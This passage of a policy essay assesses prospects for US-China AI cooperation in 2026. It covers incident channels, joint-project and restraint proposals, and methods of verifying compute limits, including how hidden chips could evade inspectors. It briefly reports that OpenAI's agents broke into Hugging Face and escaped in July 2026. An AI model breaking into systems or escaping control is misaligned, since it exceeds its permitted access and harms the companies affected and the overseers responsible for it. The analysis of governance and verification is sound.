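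Official talks then lapsed for more than two years. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume them, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In early September, Xiao pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Beijing had still not said publicly what it wanted from the talks, which left the Americans to propose most of the agenda.

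On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. A Chinese spokesman said the first session of the new AI dialogue had taken place during the same round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

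Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and at its end both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

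Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a round of talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump nevertheless told Xi that while the two of them were in charge "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump had also opposed global rules on AI at the summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as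 Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

| What they agreed | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | A statement, with no means of checking |
| A dialogue on AI (May and September 2026) | One session in September. It is unclear whether the session due in November took place |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | No public account of who would staff it or what would trigger an alert |
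| Military crisis communications (September 2026) | An agreement to sign a memorandum |
| Human involvement in major military actions (November 2026) | No public explanation of how it would work |

The last entry is based on Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (28 November 2026). *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the gaps in the incident channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

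Chinese and American analysts disagreed in September about whether any of this required trust. George Chen, a consultant, told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the alert system required both sides only to accept that they had common vulnerabilities. Sun is right about the channel itself. Suppose a partner who misuses the channel leaves a state only slightly worse off than having no channel, so that S is 1.5 and the other invented payoffs are the same as before (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2). Joining is then the better choice if the state thinks the chance that its partner will use the channel honestly is above one in three.

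Getting the other side to believe a warning is harder. Suppose an American AI agent damages a Chinese power grid, and Beijing first puts the chance of an accident at 70%. Suppose also that Washington would call after 90% of real accidents, but also after 60% of attacks, to disguise them. On these invented figures, a call raises Beijing's estimate only to 78%. If the Americans also sent computer logs that an attacker could fake 10% of the time, the estimate would rise to about 95%. But the logs might show how the agent worked and which weakness it had used, so Chen's point applies once the two sides have to exchange evidence. The record of earlier hotlines is also poor. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

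### Three proposals

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed an American-led project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. The rules would resemble Intelsat's, and America would hold a narrow majority of the votes. The other founders would be America's four partners in the codebreaking pact (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and states that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China would not be a founder, but the project would share some of its benefits with outsiders. MacAskill argues mainly that this project is more feasible than other international ones and safer than one run by America alone.

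In a 2025 paper on four possible institutions for governing AI, Haydn Belfield suggests that a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments carry out the largest training runs. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to stop the work instead. It expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, monitor those above 10²², and restrict research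 into more efficient methods. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, into monitored data centres.

| | MacAskill | Belfield | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States, close allies and chip-making countries at first | The United States, its allies and AI companies | The United States and China, then as many others as possible |
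| What they pool | Money, chips and control of the most advanced models | Money, staff and the largest training runs | Inspections and information about chips |
| Trust required | Allies must believe that the American majority will treat them fairly | The same, and governments must also trust the companies | Little goodwill, but great confidence in verification |

None of these proposals would begin with America and China training an advanced model together. The one that puts them on equal terms is a restraint agreement, and the two joint projects would start among countries that already have alliances or close ties. Beijing could therefore see an allied project much as Stalin saw the Manhattan Project.

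In MacAskill's and Belfield's schemes, the weaker partners would be exposed as Britain was after 1943. They would hand over money and perhaps control of their chip industries, and would have to hope the Americans kept sharing the results. One partial protection is to encrypt a model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, and split the key between several governments so that none could run a stolen copy alone. But the chips must decrypt the weights to use them, so whoever controlled the data centre would still have a chance to seize a working model, as a host government could seize one of Urenco's plants.

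The appeal of MIRI's proposal depends on what leaders think would happen if a state cheated. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a state gains nothing by building it first, and each side should prefer a halt that both observe. But if the first state to build it could control it, cheating might win a decisive advantage, and the payoffs resemble a prisoner's dilemma. American officials mostly talk as though the second were true. Bessent said after Shenzhen that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

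### What inspectors would have to check

Training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialised chips, so most plans begin by finding them. A few factories make the best ones, so inspectors could register each chip there and then count the chips in every data centre, which needs no new technology. Between visits, a chip could show roughly where it was by answering a coded message from a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. Nvidia has built optional software that works on this principle.

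The count would still miss smuggled chips and those sold before it started. It would also have to cover Chinese factories. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. The better China gets at making its own chips, the less inspectors can learn from the records of American companies and their suppliers.

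Large data centres are also easy to find, because they use a great deal of electricity and their cooling equipment and power lines show up in satellite images. The following figures assume that each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, and runs at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its top speed.

| Hidden H100s | Power needed | Time to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
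|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips would need more than nine months to train a model using five times as many operations. In that time, inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding the 14-megawatt building that housed them, but almost no chance of finding 16 chips in an office. Newer chips do more work per watt, which makes a given amount of computing easier to hide.

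Satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of it to see whether they produced the recorded weights. Inspectors would need to repeat only a small sample, because if 1% of the pieces are false, checking 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

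To repeat the work, inspectors need the developer's data and code, which a rival would like to steal. They could repeat it inside a sealed computer that reports only whether the record is true, much as the blocking device in the Joint Verification Experiment let through only the pulses that inspectors needed. But both governments would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the computer, and nobody has yet shown that such a system works in a rival's large data centre.

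A simpler approach is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate. Chips exchange far more data when training a large model than when answering users' questions, so a limit could prevent training while still allowing ordinary use. Engineers could build this with existing equipment. However, the limit has become a less reliable way to separate training from use, because developers now do much of their training by letting a model attempt problems and rewarding good answers. Most of that computing goes into producing answers, which looks like ordinary use.

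Internal use is the hardest to check. A company or an army can run a model in secret without releasing it, and the most worrying uses, such as designing the next model or planning cyberattacks, may look the same as permitted programming work. Inspectors could sample what the chips are doing and compare the electricity used with the work declared. They would also depend on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent layers of verification that could together make cheating hard to hide. The layers combine devices in or attached to the chips with methods that rely on people, but the researchers caution that much of the technology still has to be built and tested.

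Governments could therefore start counting chips, checking satellite images and visiting sites soon after an agreement, and would find a large secret data centre this way. They could not yet rely on technical methods to show what a declared data centre was doing. Inspectors could not verify the Shenzhen pledge by looking at an armed drone, because it looks the same from outside whether a person or a program approves its targets. Its owner can also switch from one to the other with a software update.

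### Telling dangerous AI from ordinary AI

Vaynman and Volpe apply two tests to any dual-use technology. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces, which determines how many other secrets an inspection would expose. States can still limit a technology that fails one test. If its military and civilian uses look alike but take place at a few isolated sites, inspectors can examine those sites thoroughly without learning much else. If the technology is widespread but its military form is obvious, they can check from a distance. An agreement is least likely when a technology fails both tests.

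AI in general meets neither condition. A model that can help a bank find and fix weaknesses in its software can also help an army find and attack weaknesses in an enemy's software. Companies and armed forces use the same chips, sometimes in the same buildings, so a foreign inspector would be surrounded by trade secrets and customers' data as well as military work.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman apply these tests to superintelligence alone and reach a more hopeful answer. They argue that a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI because it would need so much computing power, and that a technology nobody has built yet cannot already be part of the economy. If they are right, America and China could ban superintelligence without inspecting every business that uses a chatbot.

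A large AI project is easy to find, but its size does not show its purpose. Companies build enormous data centres to serve ordinary customers, and they can use the same buildings to train a much stronger model. There is also no clear point at which the next commercial model becomes a superintelligence project. A developer may not know in advance how capable a model will be, so even an inspector with full access might not be able to tell which kind of project it was. American officials have made the distinction harder to write down by calling all AI "super intelligence".

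Size may also become a less useful sign. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁴ in less than four and a half years. That is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. But a research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a useful idea can fit on one page.

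Katzke and Futerman's claim is strongest for the next few years, while the most advanced training still takes place in buildings that satellites can find. It supports an agreement to declare large data centres and admit inspectors to them. Their second point is weaker because, even if superintelligence itself is not part of the economy, the chips, companies and models that lead towards it already are, and inspectors would have to examine those.

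### Safety work that rivals could share

Sharing safety research is less ambitious than sharing models, but some of that research could still help a rival. Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other. They conclude that verification research and work on shared protocols are the most suitable areas for cooperation.

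Verification is a sensible choice because neither country would rely on a monitoring device that the other had built alone. Pakistani officials feared hidden switches in American nuclear locks, and Chinese officials could have the same fear about an American device attached to their chips. If engineers from both countries designed the device together and each side could take it apart, they would learn a lot about how it works without learning much about each other's models. Protocols, such as a common scale for the severity of incidents, reveal even less about the models.

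Other safety work is riskier to share. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains clues about how to make one, and the results may show what a country's best model can do. Methods for making a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful to an army. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two governments to "exchange best practices" for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments could compare how they run such tests without sharing the questions or scores.

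Publishing a technology avoids much of the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident. Z.ai had released the model to everyone, so using it required no agreement between the governments. Ding found that the United States could similarly share simple nuclear locks with Moscow just by describing them. But criminals can also read published descriptions and download open models.

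Even where sharing is safe, the negotiators may not be able to arrange it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that in both countries the people who know most about testing AI often have no power over policy, while the officials with that power lack the expertise. Xiao makes the same point and suggests starting with named contacts in the relevant agencies and a technical group that meets regularly. So far the Treasury has led the talks for the United States, alongside negotiations over tariffs.

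### Where the nuclear comparison may mislead

In 1943 governments owned the atomic secrets, so Roosevelt could order Vannevar Bush to share them. Companies own the best AI models, so a president who promised to share one would need to persuade or compel its owner. Some owners would resist. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for slowing AI development for safety's sake, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the US and the world". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plans for an alert system left out private companies, which would keep competing whatever the governments agreed.

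This is a serious difference, though not a new one. American chemical manufacturers refused to give Britain their process information during the war, even when their government was sharing its own. Intelsat and Urenco both worked through companies, under treaties that governed what the companies could disclose. A government that wants to share AI can write similar rules, but it will need the companies' engineers to make the rules work.

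AI models are also much easier to copy than bombs. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a drive the size of a pocket notebook, and a thief could send it abroad in a little over two hours over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second. The thief would then need only enough chips to run it, whereas China needed plants as large as the one at Lanzhou to make use of what Soviet specialists had taught it.

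A black-box arrangement would also work less well for AI than it did for Urenco. A French operator can run a sealed centrifuge for years without learning to make one, but a partner can use a model's answers to help train another model. If the American accusations of September are right, Chinese companies learned from American models that they could use but not see inside. A government could still make copying slower and more obvious by limiting the number of questions a partner may ask or watching for suspicious patterns.

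On the other hand, a stolen model loses its value quickly. A leading AI model may be ordinary within a year, and a partner that loses access to new ones falls behind. In this respect AI is closer to ciphers than to bombs, and governments might be able to share older models in small steps without permanent damage. But if a model became able to improve itself quickly, a single leak might be decisive.

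Britain and the United States were both afraid of Germany, but there is no shared enemy now. Xiao thinks terrorists and criminals who misuse AI offer the best starting point, because neither government wants them to succeed. That shared interest may be enough to justify warnings and some joint work on defence, but it is a much weaker motive than the threat of invasion, and each government thinks about the other's AI at least as much as about any criminal's. Bohr hoped that the danger from the technology would bring rivals together. The escape of OpenAI's agents is the kind of event that might persuade them, but it did not stop the accusations over distillation two months later.

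Rapid change makes every agreement harder to write. Intelsat's members took from 1969 to 1973 to negotiate their permanent rules and bring them into force, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time. A fixed limit on computing, or a list of restricted chips, may be useless before the treaty takes effect. Officials would have to let a technical body revise the limit or the list, which means trusting its members with decisions nobody can foresee. Rapid change also makes late detection more harmful, so under Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring would have to meet a higher standard.

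Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few large, expensive plants, so governments have something physical to count. This may make the comparison with nuclear technology more favourable to a joint AI project than it looks.

### The six conditions in 2026

| Condition | America with China | America with its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Common threat | Criminals, terrorists and accidents, but each also fears the other | The same dangers, and for many of them China's progress |
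| Complementary assets | American chips and Chinese rare earths, which each side restricts | American models and money, with Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese chip technology |
| Exposure | Very high in a joint project, low in an incident channel | Moderate for the United States, high for allies that give up their own projects |
| Outside option | Good for both | Excellent for the United States, poor for most allies |
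| Verification | Large data centres are easy to find, but their use is hard to check | Partners could see inside the project, but might not see American work outside it |
| Earlier ties | Brief talks, and a nuclear laboratory programme that ended in accusations of theft | Eighty years of shared intelligence for some, and military alliances for most |

The conditions do not support a joint project between the United States and China to build advanced AI. American officials believe they are ahead and that their lead protects them, so they would expect to gain little from Chinese help and lose a great deal from a leak. If they think getting Chinese knowledge without sharing their own would serve them at least as well as mutual sharing, more trust would not change their decision, just as it would not have changed the Military Policy Committee's decision about Britain in December 1942. China also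 has a good alternative to joining. Lim and Kok describe the country as only slightly behind, and Xiao recalls Silicon Valley's shock at how close Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come to the American models. A project under American control would offer Beijing less than it can probably achieve alone.

The conditions are better for limited exchanges, in which neither side reveals much. They may also allow restraint on very large data centres, if verification improves and leaders come to fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other. Trust between the governments would help with both, but officials could start work on warnings and verification technology before that trust exists.

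Between the United States and its allies, the conditions are much closer to those for earlier joint projects. They have shared secrets for decades, and several allies make things that the United States needs. But the United States can already buy Dutch chip-making machines and South Korean memory without giving those countries a vote over its models, so it might gain little from a joint project. Allies that want a share would probably have to make their supplies conditional on getting one. Canada got a seat on the committee that ran the atomic partnership after reminding the Americans that it could withhold its uranium.
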